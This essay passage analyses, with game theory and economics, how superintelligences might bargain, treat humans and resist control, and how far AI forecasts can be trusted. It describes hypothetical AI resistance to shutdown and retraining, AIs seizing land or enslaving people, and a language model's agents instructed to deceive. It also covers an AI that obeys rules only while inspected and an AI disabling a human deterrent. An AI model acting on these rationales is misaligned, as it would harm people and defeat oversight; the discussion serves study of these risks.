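Clifton suggested that the sides soften their commitments in advance by adding a clause under which incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of war. But if that second round always gave each side 50 units, neither would lose anything by demanding 90 in the first. A side can also discourage greedy demands without always refusing them. Suppose B thinks an even split is fair, and A demands 60. If B accepts only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise fights, A can expect 48 units (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40), so it would do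 better to ask for 50. B loses nothing by this policy, because it gets 40 units on average whether it accepts A's demand or fights.

Clifton also described *surrogate goals*, which are meant to make threats less harmful. People could design an AI to treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat to what its makers value. A threatener would then not need to threaten anything important, and carrying out the threat would do little harm.

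These safeguards work best if the sides adopt them before either makes a rigid demand. Clifton therefore suggested giving the people who supervise early AIs instructions about which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent. An AI that thought quickly and made one careless commitment could bind all later, wiser versions of itself to it.

### Language models in strategic games

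Researchers can already observe AI systems in some of these games. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested played a repeated game, and they tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which is the sort of punishment the folk theorem relies on.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied language models in games where players submit programs that can read each other. They first tested whether models could understand such programs by asking whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and informative class names were removed, and 84 per cent when nearly all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Weaker models did much better when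 asked to reason step by step, with one going from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involved chance.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told each copy to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where this helped. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies wrote a program that played ten rounds, and before writing the next one they could study the other's last program and the results so far. The programs played either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and lose two points when their opponent takes a coin of their colour.

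Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, although they were the only ones that often wrote misleading programs. All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against the cooperative ones, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The programs read their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs that resembled tit for tat and mostly reacted to the opponent's past moves. So they often cooperated by the older method of rewarding and punishing past behaviour, even though they could have used the newer method of reading each other's code.

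Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to calculate which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative agents or the deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. Although both games used the same model, instructions and method, the forecast depended on the rules of the game and, in the prisoner's dilemma, on the starting mix, as the folk theorems would lead us to expect.

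Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a less encouraging earlier experiment, in which agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's workings did not settle into cooperation. Language models may have had an advantage because their training data contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including tit for tat. The researchers acknowledged this possibility, and that they had tested only two games, each with two players.

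These experiments are better evidence about what AI systems can do than about what superintelligences would choose. The agents' goals came from a few lines of instructions, and no agent could destroy another, so there was always a later stage in which to punish cheating. The agents could read each other's programs but not the neural network that wrote them. This was enough because the programs made every move. A superintelligence that showed its rival a peaceful program would still have to prove that the program controlled its weapons and that it couldn't replace the program later.

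## How would they treat weaker parties, including humans?

Two superintelligences of similar strength have a reason to share, because each could inflict heavy losses on the other in a war. Humans might not be able to do that. In Fearon's model, a side that has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning 100 units, and would lose only 0.1 units by fighting, insists on at least 99.8. So a far stronger mind would need some other reason to leave people much. Perhaps it would gain more by trading with them, or even taxing them, than by taking everything they have.

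### Trading with a mind that is better at everything

Suppose a superintelligence can design ten medicines or repair ten server racks in an hour. A person needs an hour to repair one rack and 1,000 hours to design one medicine. The superintelligence is better at both jobs, but each hour it spends on repairs means ten fewer medicines. If ten people repair one rack each in exchange for one medicine between them, the superintelligence spends six minutes designing the medicine instead of an hour repairing racks, which saves it 54 minutes. The people get a medicine for ten hours' work instead of 1,000.

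Economists say that people have a *comparative advantage* in repairs here, because a person gives up only a thousandth of a medicine to do one, while the superintelligence gives up a whole medicine. Greater intelligence can strengthen the case for trade. If the superintelligence could design 100 medicines an hour, it would give up ten to do each repair.

The example assumes that the superintelligence is short of time, but software can copy itself and do both jobs at once. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) answered that it would still be short of something, probably computer chips or energy. If it is short of chips, it can hire people, who don't run on chips, and pay them in food and electricity. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, so it would do better to make the repairs itself and seize the power supply.

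Salib and Goldstein thought that trade could last a very long time if a superintelligence had plenty of energy and too few chips. But it would have an obvious reason to build more chips, and it could keep doing so until energy or materials ran short.

### Where the gains from trade stop protecting people

In a 2024 post on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the arithmetic of comparative advantage is based on the assumption that everyone continues to exist. Suppose the ten people who repair racks live off a hectare of farmland. If the superintelligence covered that hectare with solar panels, it could power robots that made 50 repairs in the time the people take to make ten. The superintelligence would gain more from hiring the people than from leaving them alone, but it would gain even more from taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it often wasn't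 worth feeding them. Humans would be in a similar position if copying drove wages down to the cost of a copy's hardware.

If the ten people owned the hectare and the superintelligence had to pay for it, they would be rich, because the land would be worth far more than their labour. So the better use for the land could leave them rich or starving, depending on whether anyone enforced their ownership.

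Yudkowsky was answering people who expected superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. A superintelligence that collected all the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by letting sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he would still need a reason to pay. Offering him a biscuit for $77 wouldn't work, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

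This is a good argument about a mind that doesn't care about people at all, and it also shows how little care might be enough. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. If a mind valued energy in proportion to its quantity, it would leave the Earth its sunlight as long as it valued doing so at more than that fraction of the value of everything else it could do with the Sun. But it might keep people alive without sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky noted that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight the Earth receives, would be enough for everyone.

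A superintelligence might want people for games as well as for work. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) explored this by analogy with the games that adults play with children and humans play with animals. Some of these are friendly, such as peek-a-boo, but others, such as bullfighting, harm the weaker side.

### The stationary bandit

Someone strong enough to take everything may still do better by leaving something behind. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A *roving bandit* robs a village and moves on, so he takes all he can carry. A *stationary bandit* stays and robs the same people every year, so he has to consider how much they will produce next year.

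Suppose the villagers would produce 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed them, and output falls in proportion to the tax rate $t$. The bandit's revenue is

$$R = 100\,t\,(1-t)$$

A tax of 20 per cent brings in 16 sacks, and so does a tax of 80 per cent, because the villagers then produce only 20. Revenue peaks at 25 sacks when the rate is 50 per cent. The bandit would also pay for improvements that raise revenue by more than they cost. If irrigation costs 5 sacks a year and raises potential output from 100 to 140, revenue rises from 25 to 35. Olson called this stake in other people's output an *encompassing interest*. His example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whose subjects apparently much preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving bandits.

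In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applied Olson's argument to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc and can't escape or fight back. Let $S$ be what the superintelligence gets by stealing everything now, $s$ what it gets each year afterwards from people with little reason to work, and $T$ what it gets each year from a moderate tax. If $\delta$ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's, it will tax people instead of robbing them when

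$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

Suppose stealing brings in 100 units at once and 5 a year after that, while taxing brings in 25 a year. The superintelligence will tax people rather than steal from them if its discount factor, $\delta$, is at least 0.79. Thompson expected it to be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the near future, to stop them from seeking power. Thompson warned that this impatience could make them more likely to steal.

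The formula's most important assumption is that the superintelligence cannot replace people as its source of future income. Suppose it could clear away the people, install machines on their land and get 200 units a year instead of 5. Taxing the people brings in 25 a year, so it would prefer to clear the land however patient it was, and greater patience would increase its gain from doing so. Thompson argued that people would keep producing zinc because the superintelligence had better uses for its processing power. This argument also relies on comparative advantage, and it fails for the same reason if the people's land and energy would yield more without them.

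Thompson also considered several superintelligences that each rule a territory. If people can move, a ruler that takes too much will lose them to a rival that takes less, so competition limits theft. This works only if the rulers don't collude and people can take something valuable with them, as a miner can take skills but not the mine.

In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce only enough to live on, so that they aren't worth robbing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. If the zinc is worth 10 to it and ignoring the people is worth 6, because it can spend its effort elsewhere, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at 60 per cent or more of zinc delivered now. Thompson borrowed this idea from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Unlike those bandits, a superintelligence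 might take the mine and use robots to do the producers' work.

A superintelligence might also force people to work. Thompson accepted that slavery fits his model of the stationary bandit, and argued that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output. This gives an owner a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but only while the slaves produce more than they cost.

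### Giving an AI something to lose

Thompson's superintelligence is too strong for any court to punish. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, concentrated on AIs of very roughly human ability, which might win a fight with humanity but couldn't count on it. They argued that present law pushes both sides towards conflict. An AI's owner can legally shut it down or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to differ from the owner's. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein counted shutdown and retraining as attacks, because they stop the AI from pursuing its goals, and used these illustrative payoffs:

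| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 for each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for the AI |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 for humans, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 for each |

The AI and its owner each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much either, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

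Salib and Goldstein proposed letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then earn computing time by, for example, developing a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. An AI with these rights would also have property that a court could take away. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argued that even a paperclip maximiser could work, invest and buy paperclips, although some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had.

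The result depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein left out discounting and wrote that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side must value next year's gains at more than about 80 per cent of this year's.

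Trade also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, the likelihood only has to be more than one in six. Rights could help by giving each side a public reason to expect trade, and Salib and Goldstein suggested that law could do this even if it had no other power over them.

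Salib and Goldstein cited evidence that trade makes violence less likely among people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But each group had something to offer that the other couldn't easily replace. Salib and Goldstein accepted that their proposal would fail if humans had nothing left to sell. They also opposed giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves freely, since a sudden shift in power could make attacking worthwhile again.

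### Would the law still cover humans?

Hanson thought people could be safe even with nothing to sell. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. He expected robots to respect human property if they used the same law among themselves as with humans, because breaking it would then threaten the robots too.

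Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth and 100 AIs own equal shares of the rest. Dividing up the humans' property would make each AI about 1 per cent richer. If it also gave each AI a 2 per cent chance of later losing its own property in the same way, they would all do better to leave the humans alone.

But the AIs might be able to rob humans without creating that risk. They could adopt a rule that only AIs can own property, and strictly respect one another's property. Europeans who took land from Native Americans still enforced property law among themselves.

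A case that Salib and Goldstein describe partly supports Hanson's argument. The Portuguese Inquisition took all its victims' assets, and many of the victims were wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. So robbing one group damaged the property system for others, as his argument implies. But the Inquisition continued, because it gained from the seizures while others bore most of the losses.

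Gans argued in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* (2015) that horses fared badly because they couldn't own property. He hoped that superintelligences would keep one another in check, and pointed out that in economic theory, equilibrium is Pareto-optimal under fairly general conditions. But an outcome is Pareto-optimal whenever nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If an AI owned all the food and had any other use for it, letting humans starve could be Pareto-optimal, because feeding them would leave the AI with less food for that use. Gans therefore wanted to secure human property and stop AIs from owning physical resources, whereas Salib and Goldstein wanted AIs to own property so that they would have something to lose.

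Humans could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. One reader replied to Gans that a superintelligence could easily trick people out of everything they owned, or get legislators to change the rules. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) says that an AI might also be able to change what people want, which poses a problem for the theory of markets. If an AI spent months skillfully persuading an owner to sell a farm, the sale would still technically be voluntary. Another reader asked why someone who could make an AI permanently respect property wouldn't make it respect human life instead.

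### When foresight is a weakness

In *Superior Beings* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams uses game theory to ask how people might deal with a being such as God. He found that in the game of Chicken, a superior mind can lose because of its superiority. In this game, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 to the other driver, and if they crash, each loses 10.

Suppose a human plays Chicken against a superintelligence that can foresee the human's choice, and the human knows this. If the human swerves, the superintelligence will go straight, and the human will get −1. If the human goes straight, the superintelligence will swerve to avoid a crash, and the human will get 1. So the human should go straight. Brams called this the *paradox of omniscience*. The superintelligence would do better if it couldn't foresee the human's choice, or if the human didn't know that it could.

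This would help humanity only if people made a threat they would really carry out, since a mind that could foresee their choices would recognize a bluff. A machine might be more convincing than a promise, and Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if they took over.

The threat also works only if a crash would be worse for the superintelligence than swerving. If it had backups elsewhere and would lose only 0.5 in a crash, it would go straight, because it would lose 1 by swerving. Foresight could also let it notice people building the system and disable it before they finished. Or it could commit in advance never to give way to people who exploit its foresight, and anyone who knew this would have a reason to swerve. Brams found that a player who can keep moving after the opponent has to stop can override the effects of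 omniscience. A superintelligence that thinks and acts much faster than people would often be in that position.

### Stronger minds elsewhere

A superintelligence built on Earth might someday have to deal with stronger minds. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggested that the universe may already contain far more powerful agents, such as older civilisations or the builders of a simulation we live in. He used the term *cosmic host* for the agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. If the host has norms about how newcomers should behave, a new superintelligence might follow them to avoid punishment or win cooperation.

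Even a very small chance of punishment could matter, because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing the Earth's sunlight. Suppose it believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that stronger minds will take a thousandth of its resources if it destroys humanity. Its expected loss from destroying humanity is then a billionth of its resources, about twice what it would lose by sparing the sunlight.

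But the same calculation would work for a norm that required newcomers to leave no energy unused. If the two norms were equally likely and the penalties equally large, they would cancel out. The protective norm may be more likely because any civilisation that might one day meet a stronger one would benefit from it. A host that was sure of being the strongest wouldn't benefit in this way, and it might be so far away that it would take millions of years to learn what had happened on Earth.

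Bostrom's main conclusion was that people may have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, even where those norms conflict with what people want. He didn't claim that the host would protect humans. He thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms are, so people might have to build one before they could find out whether the norms protect them.

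## How reliable are forecasts of this kind?

Nobody can yet check predictions about how superintelligences would bargain with each other or treat people. But people have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of those can now be checked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies such predictions by the method used to make them and examines five famous cases.

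Some forecasters use causal models to work out a result from the forces that produce it, as physicists do. Others extend a trend without explaining it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters who take the *outside view* group a new case with similar past ones and expect it to go the same way. Many predictions rest on philosophical argument or somebody's judgement, and most combine several methods.

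### The record so far

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when AI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which included a date for AI's arrival. When dates beyond 2100 are excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

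According to research on expertise, experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict the arrival or behaviour of superintelligence get almost no feedback. Experts are also often better at designing a simple model than at making the prediction themselves, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended breaking the problem into parts and using models where possible.

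Experts with good credentials can reason carefully and still forecast badly. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The work took decades longer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that early successes in AI would give way to disappointment, partly because computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He was right about the following decades, but he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, and they now handle ambiguous language well. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that any reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

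They also derived a prediction from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. Searle argued that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. If brains understand and programs don't, imitating human conversation should be easier with brain-like hardware than with software on ordinary computers. In 2014 it was too early to judge this prediction. Software on ordinary chips has since learned to converse fluently, while nobody has come close with brain-like hardware.

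Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, made enough specific predictions to score. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed these in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 42 per cent were "true" (27 per cent) or "weakly true" (15 per cent), and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

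The researchers found this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, such as Kurzweil's prediction that people would combine unused computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers. But nobody measured how surprising the statements were in 1999. If most engineers already expected half of them, 42 per cent would be a poor score. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, which suggests that he learned little from his mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised paying more attention to his model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, than to his judgement. Ten more years of better chips in a human society are also much easier to predict than how a new kind of mind would behave.

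### Would an AI develop Omohundro's drives, or could it?

Omohundro's argument about AI drives gives no date for checking it, so Armstrong and colleagues examined its assumptions instead. They distinguished the claim that an AI *could* develop the drives without anyone programming them from the claim that it very likely *would*.

They found strong support for the first, because each change that Omohundro described would help the AI achieve its original goal, and one plausible path is enough to show that something could happen.

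The second claim must hold for most paths, and humans seem to be a counterexample. If an AI could have any motive a human can have, an argument about nearly all intelligent agents should apply to people too. Yet people don't maximise expected utility, rarely work to become more rational, and often turn down powerful careers. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro cited people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his view, so people without that desire should count against it.

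A defender of Omohundro could say that AIs will have different motives from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The second answer has some force, since somebody who refuses a promotion because it would leave fewer evenings with their children might accept it if they could send a copy of themselves to the office. But this is speculation, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that Omohundro's paper gave no real evidence for either answer.

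They also saw a reason for an AI to avoid becoming a maximiser. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes, so an AI that didn't fully understand its own values might write the function wrongly and permanently lose something it cared about. A group of AIs might also agree not to become maximisers, to keep the group together. To predict that the drives would be dangerously strong, we also have to assume that the AI's goals are fairly simple, because a goal as complicated as human morality would forbid many ways of gaining power.

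Armstrong and colleagues still thought the argument useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. An AI's designers could explain where their system departs from the model and whether that makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues also gave some weight to the fact that defenders of the argument had found flaws in each of the easy ways critics had proposed to avoid dangerous behaviour. This is good evidence that the easy solutions don't work, but much weaker evidence that an AI would be dangerous.

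### Which abstractions can we trust?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to judge such arguments as well as about AI itself. Both relied on *abstractions*, general concepts that describe what different cases have in common. Hanson thought it was too easy to invent new ones. He preferred concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, such as those used in the economics of growth and innovation. On his account, many sets of tools have helped to improve one another, but at most three such bursts of improvement in human history substantially changed the world's growth rate. Judging a particular project by this record, an approach called the outside view, therefore gives it a very small chance of doing so.

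Yudkowsky thought the causes of growth were about to change. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart's team hadn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why early success would help AIs more than it had helped human teams.

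To see why past data couldn't settle this, suppose that chips have doubled in speed every two years while humans designed them. If the trend continues, they will be four times as fast after four years. Now suppose the designers are programs that run on the newest chips. Each doubling then makes the designers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

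Suppose chip speeds have doubled every two years. A trend model predicts that they will keep doing so. A causal model predicts that once chip designers themselves run on chips, each doubling will take half as long as the last, so chips would become infinitely fast within four years. Both models fit the past perfectly, because no designers ran on chips then. But the causal model leaves out steps that faster designers can't speed up. If building factories was such a step and took one of the original two years, every doubling would still take at least a year. A causal model can predict a change that past trends don't show, but leaving out one cause can make its prediction badly wrong.

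Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing trend-based models by asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's growth model, which treats AI as the next revolution after farming and industry, does badly on this test. If Europe had had little coal, industry might have come much later, and if the ancient Greeks had started an industrial revolution, it would probably have been slower. The dates and growth rates that Hanson extrapolated could therefore be partly accidental. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilisation continued. However, the test depends on our beliefs about what might have happened, which we cannot check.

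Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the method that produced capable AI. In Hanson's main scenario, emulations of human brains (ems) came first, but developers built capable AI with machine learning before anyone had made an em. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky criticised people who hoped to get intelligence from neural networks they didn't understand, but developers later succeeded in roughly that way. Their main question, how fast an AI would improve once it did most of the work of improving itself, is still open.

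### Rules that fail when agents adapt

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason to distrust past patterns. Economists had noticed that unemployment was usually lower when inflation was higher, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended partly on inflation taking people by surprise. Once workers and firms expected inflation, they allowed for it in their wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment. According to the *Lucas critique*, a rule that describes how people behaved under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the new policy.

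Suppose a company inspects 10,000 tasks that its AI has done, finds no violations and stops inspecting. The AI could expect inspections while it did those tasks. If it followed the rules only for that reason, its perfect record is no evidence of how it will behave without them. Superintelligences would probably adapt faster than people, and they could read people's forecasts about them.

The Lucas critique applies more strongly to some of Hanson's predictions than to others. Ems might change themselves in ways that alter the numbers he takes from human life, such as how fast workers tire. His wage argument is safer because it follows from the cost of copying and the aims of employers. Lucas recommended that economists build their models from things that a new policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Omohundro, Bostrom and Fearon all started from goals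 and constraints in this way, but we know much less about a superintelligence's goals than about a shopper's.

### Rational agents, unruly totals

Even if we knew that every agent was rational, we might be unable to predict what they would do together. In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that total demand in an economy of perfectly rational consumers can depend on prices in almost any way. Demand only has to change smoothly with prices and satisfy some basic accounting rules. For example, doubling every price must make no difference, and people can't plan to spend more than they have.

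Rationality alone doesn't guarantee that total demand for something falls when its price rises. Suppose one superintelligence owns ten chips and needs one unit of energy to run each. Another owns ten units of energy and needs four per chip because its programs are more demanding.

| Price of a chip | Chips the first wants to use | Chips the second wants to use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of energy | 5 | 2 | 7 |
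| 4 units of energy | 8 | 1.25 | 9.25 |

At the higher price, the second superintelligence wants fewer chips, as we would expect. But the first can now buy all the energy it needs by selling only two chips, so it keeps eight. Total demand for chips rises even though their price has quadrupled and both agents are doing the best they can.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result also means that an economy can have several equilibria and that prices need not move towards any of them. Repeated games have many equilibria too. Economists know from observation that total demand for most goods in human economies falls when their price rises, but this depends on how income and tastes vary among millions of buyers. A forecaster couldn't rely on such variety in an economy with a few superintelligences, each owning much of some vital resource. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result doesn't affect predictions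 about a single agent, such as whether it would resist being switched off.

### How small doubts add up

Forecasts about whole societies usually need many things to go as expected. If a forecast has eight steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all eight happen is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

This is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 90 per cent is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If we know only that each step is 90 per cent likely by itself, the answer could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no two steps ever fail at once, to 90 per cent, if they all succeed or fail together.

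Adding detail to a forecast makes it easier to picture but less likely to be true. The forecast that ems will earn barely enough to live on already depends on several conditions, and each further claim about their cities or marriages adds another.

The same arithmetic can make almost any outcome look unlikely if a sceptic divides it into enough steps. It also covers only one route to the outcome. If two independent routes each have a 43 per cent chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 68 per cent. This makes predictions such as resistance to shutdown more likely to hold, because many goals could lead to that behaviour.

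### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that we can list the possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni uses the term *unawareness* for cases where we can't, because some possibilities haven't occurred to us and we picture others too vaguely to judge them. For example, someone who had never considered that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals could reasonably have wanted to build one quickly to prevent other disasters, but considering that possibility would have reversed their conclusion.

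*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we can't use ordinary expected values in such cases, because any exact number would be arbitrary, and that we should use a range instead. Researchers call the corresponding ranges of probabilities *imprecise probabilities*. A range of 30 to 70 per cent means that our evidence doesn't support any one number in the range over the others, not that one of them is right and we haven't found it yet.

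Suppose a plan gains 10 if a superintelligence shares power and loses 10 if it doesn't, and we put the chance of sharing at 30 to 70 per cent. The plan's expected value is then between −4 and 4, so we can't say whether it is better than doing nothing. If we add a guaranteed gain of 1, a forecaster who had put the chance at exactly 50 per cent would choose the plan, but our range only moves to between −3 and 5, so we still can't say whether the plan is better.

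DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't justify preferring any action to any other on that basis. They would need some reason to expect one action to have better consequences overall, and he thinks they understand the consequences too poorly to have such a reason. They could still act on other values, such as honesty.

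*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that people might still form reasonable expectations about a very hard question if they investigated it carefully enough. DiGiovanni can partly avoid this objection, because his argument concerns what people can justify now. But he still has to explain why we may trust our best guesses in ordinary life. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when our understanding becomes too poor for us to trust them. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Your guess that a sandwich is safe to eat doesn't depend on such choices, because you know roughly how sandwiches affect people and have safely eaten many before.

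Political forecasting is somewhere in between. Skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for wars and elections without listing everything that could happen, and they do better than chance. This is good evidence that people can reason usefully even when they haven't thought of every possibility. But these forecasters have had years of feedback on events in a familiar world. Another reply is that the considerations we haven't thought of will cancel out on average. DiGiovanni objects that we have no reason to expect an exact balance, since we may tend to notice some kinds of considerations and miss others.

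In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a contest for replies to his argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Thornley won first prize by arguing that a range of probabilities can still rule out some actions. Suppose an event has a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. Action A is worth 10 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, B is worth 0 if it happens and 10 if it doesn't, and C is worth 4 either way. At every probability in the range, either A or B has an expected value of at least 5, so C is never the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B always has an expected value of 5, so it is always better than C.

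This doesn't tell us whether to choose A or B. One judge thought an action gets only weak support from being the best choice at some probability in the range, since it might be terrible at another. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticised the rule that we can prefer an action only if it does better at every point in the range. Under this rule, we couldn't prefer a plan worth between −1 and 1,000 to doing nothing. Vinding suggested that one action could instead be better than another *to a degree*, but a judge thought the edges of our ranges were too vague for this to help much. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni himself.

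His argument is strongest against attempts to add up all the consequences of an action. Whether a superintelligence would try to protect its final goals is a much narrower question, and even a wide range of probabilities can be enough to answer it. A range of 60 to 95 per cent justifies betting at even odds that it would, because every value is above 50 per cent, but a range of 5 to 95 per cent gives no reason to bet either way.
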